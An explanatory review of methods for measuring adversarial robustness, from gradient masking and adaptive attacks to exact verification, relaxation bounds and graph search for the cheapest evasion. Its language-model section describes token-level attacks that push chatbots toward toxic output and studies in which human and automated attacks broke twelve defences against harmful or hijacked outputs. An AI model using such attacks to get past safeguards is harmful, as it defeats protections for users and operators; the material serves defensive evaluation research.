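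Some attack tools that lose adversarial examples to rounding are easy to repair. The fast gradient method's default budget of 0.3 equals 76.5 pixel levels, and changing it to 76/255 eliminated the loss. Carlini and Wagner had proposed searching the whole-number images near the rounded one. On MNIST, this recovered many of the lost adversarial examples without increasing the distance. The researchers also adjusted the settings of nine other attacks, but only three improved, and those needed larger changes to the image or more queries.

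MIPVerify is a verification tool, so its result shows that the problem also affects exact methods. As with the bot detector, a lower bound for real-valued inputs still holds for whole-number ones. But the accompanying adversarial example gives an upper bound for stored images only after the evaluator has rounded it, rerun the classifier and measured the new distance.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients when it makes them zero, random or misleading without moving the adversarial examples any further away. Goodfellow did this deliberately by putting a staircase function in front of a fragile network. Masking can also arise by accident, as when adversarial training against a single attack produces a classifier whose gradients mislead that attack. An evaluator who then tests with the same attack will overestimate the attacker's cost.

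Comparing attacks can reveal gradient masking. A white-box attack has more information than a query-only or transfer attack, so it should do better. If a weaker attack, or even random noise, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are probably misleading.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) runs five checks taken from the work of Athalye and colleagues (2018), who had drawn attention to the problem:

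| Check | Result for the defended classifier |
|---|---|
| More steps should help | accuracy 76.81% after one step of PGD, 44.83% after 40 |
| A transfer attack should do worse | accuracy 70.13% under transfer, 44.83% under direct attack |
| An unlimited budget should always succeed | accuracy 0% |
| Random points shouldn't find what PGD missed | none found among 100,000 points per image |
| Larger budgets should help | accuracy 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

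The paper's results are not enough to support its conclusion that its method doesn't use gradient masking. Random sampling seldom finds an adversarial example for an image with thousands of values, so finding none is weak evidence. The first result could also be a sign of masking, because *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats a large drop between a single-step attack and a stronger one as a warning sign. The drop here is 32 points, though a small first step that used only part of the budget could also explain it.

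### Defences that failed against adapted attacks

The stronger test is an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. The evaluator asks why existing attacks fail against it and changes them accordingly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls an evaluation that doesn't attempt this "fundamentally flawed". It also suggests ways to check the adapted attack. If the defence makes random choices, the evaluator can fix them at one value, and the attack should then succeed. If it still fails, the problem is probably the attack rather than the randomness. The attack should also work on the model without the defence.

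Many defences looked costly to evade until someone did this. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that, after work by Athalye and colleagues, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to make testing more reliable, and that the measured accuracy of many apparently robust models fell significantly. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues still say that many evaluations of defences lack rigour, and cite a 2020 paper by Tramèr and others among their evidence.

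*Auto-ART* describes two recent cases. In the first, certain training settings for TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, caused masking that made classifiers look more robust than they were. In the second, researchers tested defences that clean each image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), but their software calculated the gradients through that model incorrectly.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same mistake in privacy research, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training data. Researchers developed defences that alter the gradients but kept testing them with fixed attacks. Simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

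An attack that earlier researchers called adaptive isn't a sufficient test of a new defence if it was adapted to something else. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that feeds misleading scores to query-only attackers, and reports that it withstands two adaptive attacks better than two rival defences do. One of those attacks averages over repeated outputs to cancel randomness. But the defence shifts the scores in a fixed direction, and the paper notes that averaging doesn't remove such a shift. The attack's failure was therefore predictable, and is little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who tries to estimate the shift and correct for it.

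*Fluently Lying* (2026) is more cautious. It studies an object detector on which white-box attacks had a large effect and transfer attacks had almost none. The paper treats this as evidence against gradient masking, but leaves query-only attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

### AttackBench

Even a well-designed attack can fail because of its implementation. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of them on four ImageNet models.

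Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. This limit counted both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. The benchmark kept the closest adversarial example each attack found, because some implementations return the last one instead. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget, the researchers divided the passes among ten runs. They doubled or halved the budget until one run had succeeded and another had failed, then narrowed the range between those two budgets.

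The score uses the robustness–perturbation curve, which is lower for a stronger attack. The reference is the curve of all the attacks pooled, using the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. Let ε_0 be the budget at which the reference leaves no image correctly labelled, ρ the accuracy on unaltered images, A the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε_0, and A_ref the same area for the reference. Then

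optimality = (ρ × ε_0 - A) / (ρ × ε_0 - A_ref).

An attack that never succeeds within ε_0 scores 0, and one that matches the reference on every image scores 100 per cent. The final score is the average over the models. On CIFAR-10, the highest and lowest scores were:

| Distance | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| L_1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD (ART library), 25.6% |
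| L_2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | BIM (ART library), 22.6% |
| L_infinity | APGD_t, 97.6% | BB (Foolbox library), 32.0% |

The L_1 version of APGD, which adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9 per cent in the original code but 25.6 per cent in the ART library. The researchers traced the drop to ART's default of starting from five random points instead of one, which meant the attack used up its 2,000 passes before trying the smaller budgets. More starts normally make an attack stronger, and ART's version might do much better without the pass limit. The score therefore applies only to a particular implementation with its default settings and a limited number of passes.

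Defaults mattered on ImageNet too. In L_2, APGD scored 95.9 per cent in the AdvLib library and 36.2 per cent in the original code, which maximised a different loss. The two versions had performed about equally well on CIFAR-10. An evaluator can't assume that an implementation that worked on one dataset will work on another.

An attack can also score highly while needing much larger distances than the reference. Suppose the model labels 100 images correctly before any attack, and the reference finds adversarial examples at distance 1 for 99 of them and at distance 20 for the last, so that ε_0 is 20. The area under the reference curve is the average distance, 1.19. An attack that needs twice the distance on every image has an area of 2.18, since any distance above 20 counts as 20. Its score is (20 - 2.18) / (20 - 1.19), or about 95 per cent.

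More importantly, the reference is itself only an upper bound on the true minimum. A score of 100 per cent would mean that no other attack in the pool found anything closer, but something closer could still exist. If every attack in the pool started at x = 0 in the one-feature example and went downhill, they would all score 100 per cent at three times the minimum cost. The reference is least trustworthy for one of the five CIFAR-10 models, because that model's defence obscures its gradients and all 102 implementations are gradient-based.

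### Tests with a known answer

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguishes between these explanations by running attacks on cases where an adversarial input is known to exist. The question arose from tests of two existing attacks that change up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) to make language models produce toxic text. The stronger one, ARCA, succeeded in up to 84 per cent of cases against GPT-2, an early model with no safety training, but in at most 8 per cent against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such text.

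To see whether the low figure reflected Vicuna's robustness, the researchers built test cases for GPT-2 by brute force. They took a short text and tried every possible opening sequence of a given length in front of it, or a million random ones when there were too many to try. They then looked for an output that appeared only rarely. GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but a few openings make it print a closing bracket instead. The researchers then tested whether the attack could find any opening that produced the rare output. The outputs weren't toxic, but each case was certain to have a solution because brute force had already found one.

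| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed nearly nine solutions in ten, so its failures against Vicuna were poor evidence of robustness. It still failed most of the time when given extra tokens, which can only make the task easier. The researchers set the rare outputs to appear about once in a million sequences, so a million random tries would find a solution about 63 per cent of the time, although ARCA may have used far fewer tries.

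The tests covered only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much compute, and they could include only solutions common enough for brute force to find. An attack that passed might still miss rarer solutions.

Evaluators can test costs the same way. If the evaluator already knows of an adversarial example at cost 4, found by brute force or any other method, an attack that returns one at cost 6 for the same input has failed, even though it evaded the classifier. A small model with a computable minimum, such as the whole-number bot detector, gives a stricter test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends trying newly invented attacks on models deliberately made easy to evade.

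### Language models

Rando and colleagues argue that language models make this harder. A wrong label from an image classifier is easy to recognise, but a chatbot's usual failure is a harmful answer, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but the judge can make mistakes or be open to attack itself. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. A chatbot that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so the evaluator has to measure usefulness as well.

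Attacks on chatbots also have no natural cost function. An L_p budget made sense for images because the changed picture had to keep its original meaning, but a chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore usually allow any prompt, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. Without a cost for each prompt, c* is undefined. It is also unclear which attacks should count, since asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence can produce harmful output without revealing a new weakness.

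The search is also weaker for text, which changes in discrete steps, so gradients don't help much in finding attacks. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do, whereas automated attacks had been better against image classifiers. Results can also be impossible to reproduce because companies update their models without announcing it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks on 12 well-known defences against harmful or hijacked outputs. The methods ranged from human attackers to algorithms based on language models, and together they broke every defence fully or substantially. The paper criticises the common practice of testing a defence on a fixed set of old prompts that worked against earlier models. Such a test has the same flaw as running an unmodified image attack on a new defence. The paper describes the state of evaluation as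 worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the more favourable view that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from artificial exercises to real threats. They reply that researchers who can't solve well-defined problems have little hope of solving vague ones. For scientific work, they recommend narrower questions that researchers can state formally. They mention, for example, allowing the attacker only a prefix of fixed length. That would restore a budget, counted in tokens, and an evaluator could again ask how many tokens an attack needs and whether a shorter one exists.

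## Computing the minimum, or a lower bound, for a neural network

For a ReLU network, a solver can sometimes prove that no evasion has a lower cost than a given one. The problem is NP-complete in general, but solvers often finish on small networks. Comparing heuristic attacks with the minima found this way shows how far the attacks are from optimal. On larger networks, faster methods can give a lower bound on the minimum cost instead.

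### Exact attacks on ReLU networks

The one-feature classifier that misled gradient descent is itself a small ReLU network. Its score is

f(x) = 5(x + 1) - 6 max(0, x + 0.5) + (1/3) max(0, x).

The original input is x = 0, and an input evades when its score is 0 or less. Each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs 0), and the score is linear within each of the four on–off patterns:

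| First unit | Second unit | Where this happens | Score | Cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x up to -0.5 | 5x + 5 | x = -1, cost 1 |
| on | off | x from -0.5 to 0 | 2 - x | none |
| on | on | x from 0 upwards | 2 - 2x/3 | x = 3, cost 3 |
| off | on | nowhere | | none |

The patterns cover every possible input, so the lowest cost in the table, 1, is c*. Gradient descent explored only the third row.

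Larger networks have too many patterns to list, but a mixed-integer program describes them all at once, using linear constraints and some variables that must be 0 or 1. Let z be the input to a ReLU unit and y its output, and suppose that within the budget z can range from l (below 0) to u (above 0). A switch s is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The constraints are

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · s
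- y ≤ z - l · (1 - s).

When s is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. When s is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. The four constraints together therefore allow only y = max(0, z). Computing narrow limits l and u beforehand reduces the solver's work, because a unit whose input can't change sign within the budget needs no switch.

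The rest of the network is already linear. An L_infinity budget adds two inequalities per feature, and evasion means a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. The solver can then minimise the distance or determine whether an evasion exists within a given distance.

With yes-or-no queries, the evaluator can narrow the bounds on c* by binary search. In the example, gradient descent gives an upper bound of 3, and the lower bound starts at 0. A query at 1.5 finds an evasion, say x = -1.2, which lowers the upper bound to 1.2. Queries at 0.6 and then 0.9 find none, so c* lies between 0.9 and 1.2. Each query at least halves the gap between the bounds, so twelve queries reduce a gap of 3 to less than 0.001.

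### Ninety searches on a digit classifier

Carlini and colleagues used this kind of search, with Reluplex as the solver, to evaluate the Carlini–Wagner attack. They took ten MNIST digits and targeted all nine wrong labels for each, which makes 90 image–target pairs. Their network had about 20,000 weights but only 72 hidden units, and it labelled 97 per cent of digits correctly. They also tested a copy that had undergone adversarial training.

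| Network and distance | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L_infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L_1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L_infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L_1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

L_1 searches were slower partly because the solver uses an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to express the absolute value of that pixel's change.

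The average gap of 11.6 per cent is small enough for many purposes, but some individual gaps are 30 or 40 per cent. For one digit, a 9, the minima on the adversarially trained network were 21 to 47 per cent below the attack's results.

The average also covers only the finished searches, which were not typical. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean L_infinity distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished pairs and 0.063 for all 90, so the 52 unfinished pairs averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the mean for the finished pairs. The size of the attack's error on the unfinished pairs is unknown.

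The same data also show the effect of adversarial training, a defence. For 35 of the pairs, the L_infinity search finished on both networks, and the mean minimum on these pairs was 0.039 without adversarial training and 0.165 with it. The paper calls this a 423 per cent improvement, but the new mean is 4.2 times the old one, a rise of about 323 per cent. The mean distance found by the attack rose similarly, from 0.042 to 0.18, but the exact minima prove that the defence moved the adversarial examples further away and did not merely confuse the attack. For 7 of the 35 pairs, however, the minimum fell, by an average of 12.8 per cent.

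The proof covers these pairs and these two networks, and it concerns chosen wrong labels. If an attacker will accept any wrong label, the minimum for an image is the lowest of the nine minima for the individual labels, so a single unfinished search can leave it uncertain.

### Pooled attacks compared with exact minima

Marro and Lombardi made the comparison on a much larger scale. They used 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, and trained nine networks for each dataset, each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image and network, they kept the closest adversarial example found by any of seven methods, including PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and random noise. They then computed the exact L_infinity minimum with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver.

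| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool's average excess over the minimum, slow settings | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Pool's average excess, fast settings | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Results within 1/255 of the minimum, slow settings | 80% | 98% |
| R² between pool and minimum, slow settings | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Cases left out because the solver did not finish | 12.0% | 16.3% |

R² measures how well a straight line predicts one quantity from another, and 1 is a perfect fit. The pool therefore overestimated c* by a small and very predictable amount. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, roughly one per image-network pair. The attacks with fast settings took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

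This is the strongest evidence that a good pool of attacks comes close to c*, but the conditions favoured the attacks. The networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 networks with only ordinary training labelled about half of unaltered images correctly. The researchers spent about four months looking for architectures that balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish. They measured only L_infinity and excluded the cases the solver could not settle. For one CIFAR-10 network, the solver settled only 56 per cent of cases. If unsettled cases are also harder for gradient attacks, the true average gap is larger than the one reported.

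Because the overestimate is so regular, an evaluator can correct for it. Marro and Lombardi fitted a line that should lie above the true distance for only 1 per cent of images. On images they had not used for fitting, the share was between 0.9 and 1.2 per cent with the slow settings. Fitting the line requires exact minima for a sample of images on the same network, so the method cannot be used where the solver never finishes. The true distance for a particular image can still be below the line.

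### A correction with a proof near the boundary

*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) proves a correction that needs no solver. For each rival label, the method calculates the gradient once, at the original input, and follows that direction in a straight line until the label changes. The shortest of these distances, t, is an upper bound on the L_2 minimum because the input at that distance is misclassified.

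Close to a smooth boundary, the gradient points almost directly at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary there is almost flat. The straight line therefore can't be much longer than the shortest route. Brau and colleagues prove that, within a certain radius of the boundary,

t / 1.46 ≤ c* ≤ t.

A line of length 0.5, for example, would put c* between 0.34 and 0.5.

The left-hand inequality can fail outside that radius, and the calculation does not show when this happens. In the one-feature example, the line from x = 0 runs to x = 3, and dividing by 1.46 gives a supposed lower bound of about 2.05, twice the true minimum.

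The radius depends on the smallest gradient and the sharpest curvature near the boundary, which nobody can compute for a real network. The researchers estimated it from data, using the best of three heuristic attacks in place of the true minimum. They then ran four attacks with budgets of t / 1.46. Inside the estimated radius, none succeeded on MNIST digits or German traffic signs, but a few did on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The theorem is sound, but because the radius is estimated, the result is only an estimate of a lower bound.

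The estimate takes little compute, at about 16 evaluations per rival label. It exceeded the smallest known adversarial distance for at most 0.5 per cent of images on each dataset. Estimates from CLEVER, the sampling method that Goodfellow criticised, did so for 32 to 67 per cent, but the comparison limited CLEVER to 20 evaluations instead of the recommended 512,000 or so.

### Lower bounds from relaxation

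A relaxation replaces the network's constraints with looser ones that are easier to solve. The looser constraints allow every combination of values that an input can produce, along with some that no input can. If this larger set contains no evasion, then no real input evades the network.

The simplest version bounds each part of the network separately. In the one-feature example with budget ε, the term 5(x + 1) is at least 5 - 5ε, the first ReLU is at most 0.5 + ε, and the second is at least 0. The score is therefore at least

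(5 - 5ε) - 6(0.5 + ε) = 2 - 11ε.

This is positive only for budgets below 0.18, so it proves that c* is at least 0.18. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest value of the first term, at x = -ε, with the highest value of the ReLU, at x = ε, and no single input gives both.

A linear relaxation keeps track of x. It takes the mixed-integer constraints and lets the switch s be any number from 0 to 1, which leaves

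y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z - l) / (u - l).

These three lines form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. With ε = 0.9, the first unit's input ranges from -0.4 to 1.4, so its output is at most 0.78(x + 0.9) and the score is at least 0.33x + 0.8. This lower bound is smallest at x = -0.9, where it equals 0.5, so no input within 0.9 evades. The same calculation rules out evasion for every budget below 1, so here the relaxation gives c* exactly.

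It rarely does so well on a larger network. The gap between the triangle's top edge and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals u/2 if l = −u, so wider limits leave more slack. Slack in one layer's outputs widens the limits for the next layer, which makes its triangles larger, so the error accumulates with depth. A larger budget also increases the error because more units could be either on or off.

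When a relaxation is inconclusive, the verifier can split a unit into its two cases, on and off, and bound each separately. This method is called branch and bound. At ε = 0.9, the simplest lower bound on the example's score is 2 - 9.9 = -7.9, which is inconclusive. If the first unit is off, x is at most -0.5 and the score, 5x + 5, is at least 0.5. If it is on, the score is at least 2 - 0.9 = 1.1. The score is positive in both cases, so one split is enough here. With many undecided units, the number of cases can double at each split, so the verifier may run out of time.

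Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, distinguish complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, from incomplete ones, which can fail to certify a robust input. A certificate from any sound verifier is valid, so an evaluator can combine results from several verifiers, as with attacks. In one MNIST test, a linear relaxation certified 14 per cent of images and a semidefinite relaxation certified 22 per cent. Using the semidefinite relaxation only where the linear one failed certified 36 per cent and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 minutes for the semidefinite relaxation alone. In theory the semidefinite relaxation, which is tighter, should have certified every image the linear one did, but it often failed to converge.

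### L_2 budgets

Fast verifiers usually propagate linear bounds through the network layer by layer. This suits an L_infinity budget, which limits each feature separately, but for an L_2 budget the verifiers first replace the ball of allowed inputs with the box around it. With n features, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image.

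Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, avoid the box. Their idea is easiest to see with two ReLU units, whose inputs x_1 and x_2 lie within an L_2 distance of 1 from zero. Since max(0, x) equals x/2 + |x|/2,

max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)/2 + (|x_1| + |x_2|)/2.

The last term can reach 1 inside the box but at most √2/2, about 0.71, inside the ball, so an upper bound that uses the ball is tighter by a factor of √2. With n units, the factor is √n. Chiu and colleagues derive such bounds from a semidefinite relaxation but add only one parameter per layer, so their method is fast enough for networks that full semidefinite methods can't handle.

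They tested it on 200 images per network. These are the results for five CIFAR-10 networks, with an L_2 distance budget of 8/255 for ConvLarge and 24/255 for the others. Alpha-CROWN is a leading method that uses the box.

| Network | Certified by alpha-CROWN | Certified by SDP-CROWN | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A | 7.5% | 49% | 55.5% |
| CNN-B | 0% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CNN-C | 24.5% | 42.5% | 47% |
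| ConvDeep | 22.5% | 46% | 50.5% |
| ConvLarge | 2.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

ConvLarge has about 2.5 million parameters and 65,000 units. Adding branch and bound to alpha-CROWN raised the share of images it certified on that network to only 5 per cent and took nearly five minutes per image, compared with 73 seconds per image for SDP-CROWN.

These networks were easier to certify than most because the researchers had retrained all of them to keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants small. Multiplying those constants was enough to certify 47.5 per cent of images for ConvLarge. The budgets were also far smaller than the L_2 budget of 1 that Laidlaw and colleagues used.

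### What a bracket supports

True robust accuracy is the fraction of images that the network labels correctly under every change within the budget. It is at least the certified share and at most the share that survives an attack. For ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN certified 127 of the 200 images, and 145 remained correct under PGD. The network mislabelled the other 55, either from the start or under the attack. The remaining 18 images are undecided, so the true figure is between 63.5 and 72.5 per cent.

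More than half of the images have a c* of at least 8/255, so the median c* is also at least 8/255, whatever the values for the 18 undecided images. With alpha-CROWN alone, the bracket would run from 2.5 to 72.5 per cent, and the median could be on either side of the budget. The network is the same, so the bracket would be wider only because the verifier is weaker.

Brackets also show when a ranking is certain. At 24/255, CNN-A's robust accuracy is between 49 and 55.5 per cent and CNN-C's is between 42.5 and 47, so CNN-A is more robust on these images. The order of CNN-A and CNN-B is uncertain. CNN-B has the higher accuracy under PGD, 59.5 per cent against 55.5, but its lower bound is 49.5, so CNN-A could be more robust.

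A bracket holds for the images tested, the distance used and the budget. A certified share of 63.5 per cent on 200 images has a sampling error of about 7 points either way as an estimate for all CIFAR-10 images. To bracket c* for a single image, the evaluator can run the verifier at increasing budgets. The largest budget it certifies is the lower bound, and the distance to the closest adversarial example found by an attack is the upper bound.

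### The scale of current verifiers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition. Thirteen tools took part, and the winner combines alpha-CROWN's bounds with branch and bound. In each task, a tool receives a network, a set of allowed inputs and a time limit, and must produce a proof or a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero.

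The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is thousands of times the size of the network that Carlini and colleagues used. Its tasks allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool can solve every task on it.

The tasks for vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, show the difficulty better. Their proposers cut the networks to two or three layers, and accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is about 60 per cent. The L_infinity budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The tasks leave out images for which PGD found an adversarial example or a simple relaxation gave a proof of robustness, so results on them don't measure the networks' overall robustness.

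Even exact methods depend on computer arithmetic. Many verifiers assume unlimited precision, but the network runs with rounding, so a counterexample close to the boundary may evade in only one of the two calculations. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to respect the input limits exactly. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. The closest adversarial example lies right at the boundary, so the result of an exact attack needs to be rerun through the network, just as an image does after its pixel values are rounded to whole numbers.

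### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large for these verifiers, a defender can change the classifier instead. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies with each label can't change much.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, suppose the network gives the winning label to a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then keeps that label for every change with an L_2 length below

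σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, the certified distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The calculation treats the network as a black box, so its size affects only the running time.

The certificate is probabilistic because the evaluator estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a distance of 0.62. At that confidence level, up to one certificate in a thousand may overstate p, whereas the proofs from relaxation have no such error rate.

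Brau and colleagues point out that the proof covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. The original network might mislabel a region right beside the input, so small that only one noisy copy in a million lands there. The smoothed classifier's label would not change, but an attacker could evade the original network by moving a tiny distance into that region. The certified distance is therefore a lower bound on c* only if the defender deploys the smoothed classifier, which requires many network evaluations for each input.

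## Finding the cheapest valid input by graph search

The verifiers in the previous section use L_p distances over continuous inputs, so they don't apply directly when only some inputs are valid or when each change has its own cost. But if an evaluator can describe the attacker's options as a transformation graph, c* is the cost of the cheapest path from the original input to one that evades, and shortest-path algorithms can find it exactly.

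### Uniform-cost search

Uniform-cost search keeps a queue of the inputs it has reached, each with the lowest cost found so far for reaching it. It repeatedly removes the input with the lowest cost. If that input evades, the search stops. Otherwise, the search generates every input one permitted change away and adds these to the queue. The first evading input to leave the queue costs exactly c*, because every input still in the queue costs at least as much and further changes can only add to the cost.

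The drawback is that the search explores every low-cost input, including those that are not on the path to the one it returns. On the whole-number bot detector, with score 5 - 2a - b and a cost of 1 per step, it explores all six accounts within two steps of the start before it returns one three steps away.

Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a two-feature detector on which each feature can go up or down by one. With at most 30 changes, they give an upper limit of 4^30 inputs, which would take 36 years to explore at a nanosecond each. That figure counts sequences of moves, many of which lead to the same input. If each feature can move at most 30 steps either way, it has 61 possible values, so there are at most 61 × 61 = 3,721 different inputs. A search that keeps track of the inputs it has visited, as theirs does, would finish almost at once. The difficulty comes from the number of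 features, since ten features with 20 values each already give about 10^13 inputs.

### A*

A* (pronounced "A star") ranks each input in the queue by g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost of evading. The estimate is admissible if it is never too high.

With an admissible estimate, A* still returns a cheapest evasion. Until the search ends, the queue contains an input n that lies on a cheapest path to evasion and has been reached at its lowest possible cost. Since h(n) does not overestimate the remaining cost, g(n) + h(n) is at most c*. An evading input has h = 0, so one that costs more than c* has a total above c*, and the search removes n before it.

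By the same argument, the lowest total in the queue is a lower bound on c* throughout the search, so an evaluator who runs out of time can still report that bound. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) describes search methods that track this bound as they run.

The summary table in Kulynych and colleagues' paper ranks inputs by the price of the latest change plus the estimate, so its g leaves out everything the attacker paid earlier. This is probably a mistake, but a program that followed the table could miss the minimum. In the priced bot example, a unit of a costs $4, a unit of b costs $1, and a seller offers one of each for $2. A search that always took the lowest-priced next change would buy five units of b for $5, although the minimum cost c* is $4.

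### Why the distance to the boundary is admissible

Suppose the cost of each change is its length under some norm. Kulynych and colleagues estimate the remaining cost from x as r(x), the distance from x to the nearest evading point, which can be any vector of real numbers, even one that isn't a valid input. The proof that this estimate never exceeds the true cost takes three steps.

1. Let x' be any valid input that evades. It is one of the points that r(x) takes into account, so r(x) is at most ‖x - x'‖.
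2. By the triangle inequality, a straight line is never longer than a route through intermediate points. So ‖x - x'‖ is at most the total length of the changes on any path from x to x'.
3. The price of each change equals its length, so this total is the cost of the path.

So r(x) is at most the cost of the cheapest path from x to an evasion. The proof also works if some changes cost more than their length, and any lower bound on r(x) can replace it as the heuristic. Zero is admissible too, but A* then becomes uniform-cost search.

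For a linear classifier, r(x) is the closed form from the first section. On the whole-number bot detector in L_1, it is the score divided by 2, which gives 2.5 at the start. If the operator can only add activity, A* proceeds as follows:

| Account explored | Added to the queue (cost so far + estimate) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0): 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and (0, 1): 1 + 2 = 3 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0): 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and (1, 1): 2 + 1 = 3 |
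| (2, 0) | (3, 0): 3 + 0 = 3 and (2, 1): 3 + 0 = 3 |

Every account left in the queue now has a total of 3, so no account can evade at a lower cost. If the search breaks ties in favor of evading accounts, it stops here with c* = 3. It has explored three accounts, half as many as uniform-cost search.

### Weighted A*

A* can still take too long. Weighted A* addresses this by ranking the queue by g + W × h, with a weight W above 1. Kulynych and colleagues write the weight as ε, which usually denotes a budget. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) explains that the weight makes the search favor inputs near the goal, so it heads for a solution instead of checking every alternative.

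The answer may no longer be the cheapest, but its cost C is at most W × c*. When an evading input leaves the queue, its total is C, and no other input in the queue has a lower one. The input n on the cheapest path is still in the queue, so

C ≤ g(n) + W × h(n) ≤ W × (g(n) + h(n)) ≤ W × c*.

In the priced bot example without the bundle, a dollar lowers the score by at most one point, so the score is an admissible estimate of the remaining cost in dollars. With W = 4, the first unit of a has a total of 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 and the first unit of b has 1 + 4 × 4 = 17. The search therefore adds a twice and returns (2, 1) for $9, although the true minimum is $5. The result is within the guaranteed factor of 4 of the minimum, but that guarantee implies only that c* is at least $2.25.

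The queue gives a better bound. When the search stops, the lowest unweighted total in the queue is $5, for (0, 1), so c* must be at least $5. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (Holte, Majadas and colleagues, 2019) studies corrections of this kind, which an evaluator can make after the search with almost no extra computation.

They also measured how loose the factor W is on 568 standard planning problems, using six kinds of estimate and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the estimates, at least half the answers were exactly minimal at every weight, and three quarters were below 1.15 times the minimum. On other problems, such as sliding-tile puzzles and vehicle routing, exact minima were less common, but the worst errors were smaller. The 568 problems were those that every combination of weight and estimate could solve within half an hour,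 so results on harder problems might differ.

### The cost of evading a Twitter-bot detector

Kulynych and colleagues applied these methods to 1,289 Twitter accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, which people had labelled as bots or humans. The features included the numbers of posts and replies, the age of the account and the apps its owner posted from. The researchers split each numerical feature into 20 buckets and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier. The classifier was right for 88 per cent of accounts, compared with 65 per cent for the baseline. They then attacked the 41 test accounts that it classified as bots.

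Each permitted change moved one feature to an adjacent bucket, or added or removed one app. The model stores a bucketed feature as a row of zeros with a single 1, so each change alters two entries and has an L_1 length of 2. Moving a feature by three buckets therefore takes a path with a total length of 6, although the direct L_1 distance is 2. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance never exceeds the path length, so the distance to the boundary remains an admissible heuristic.

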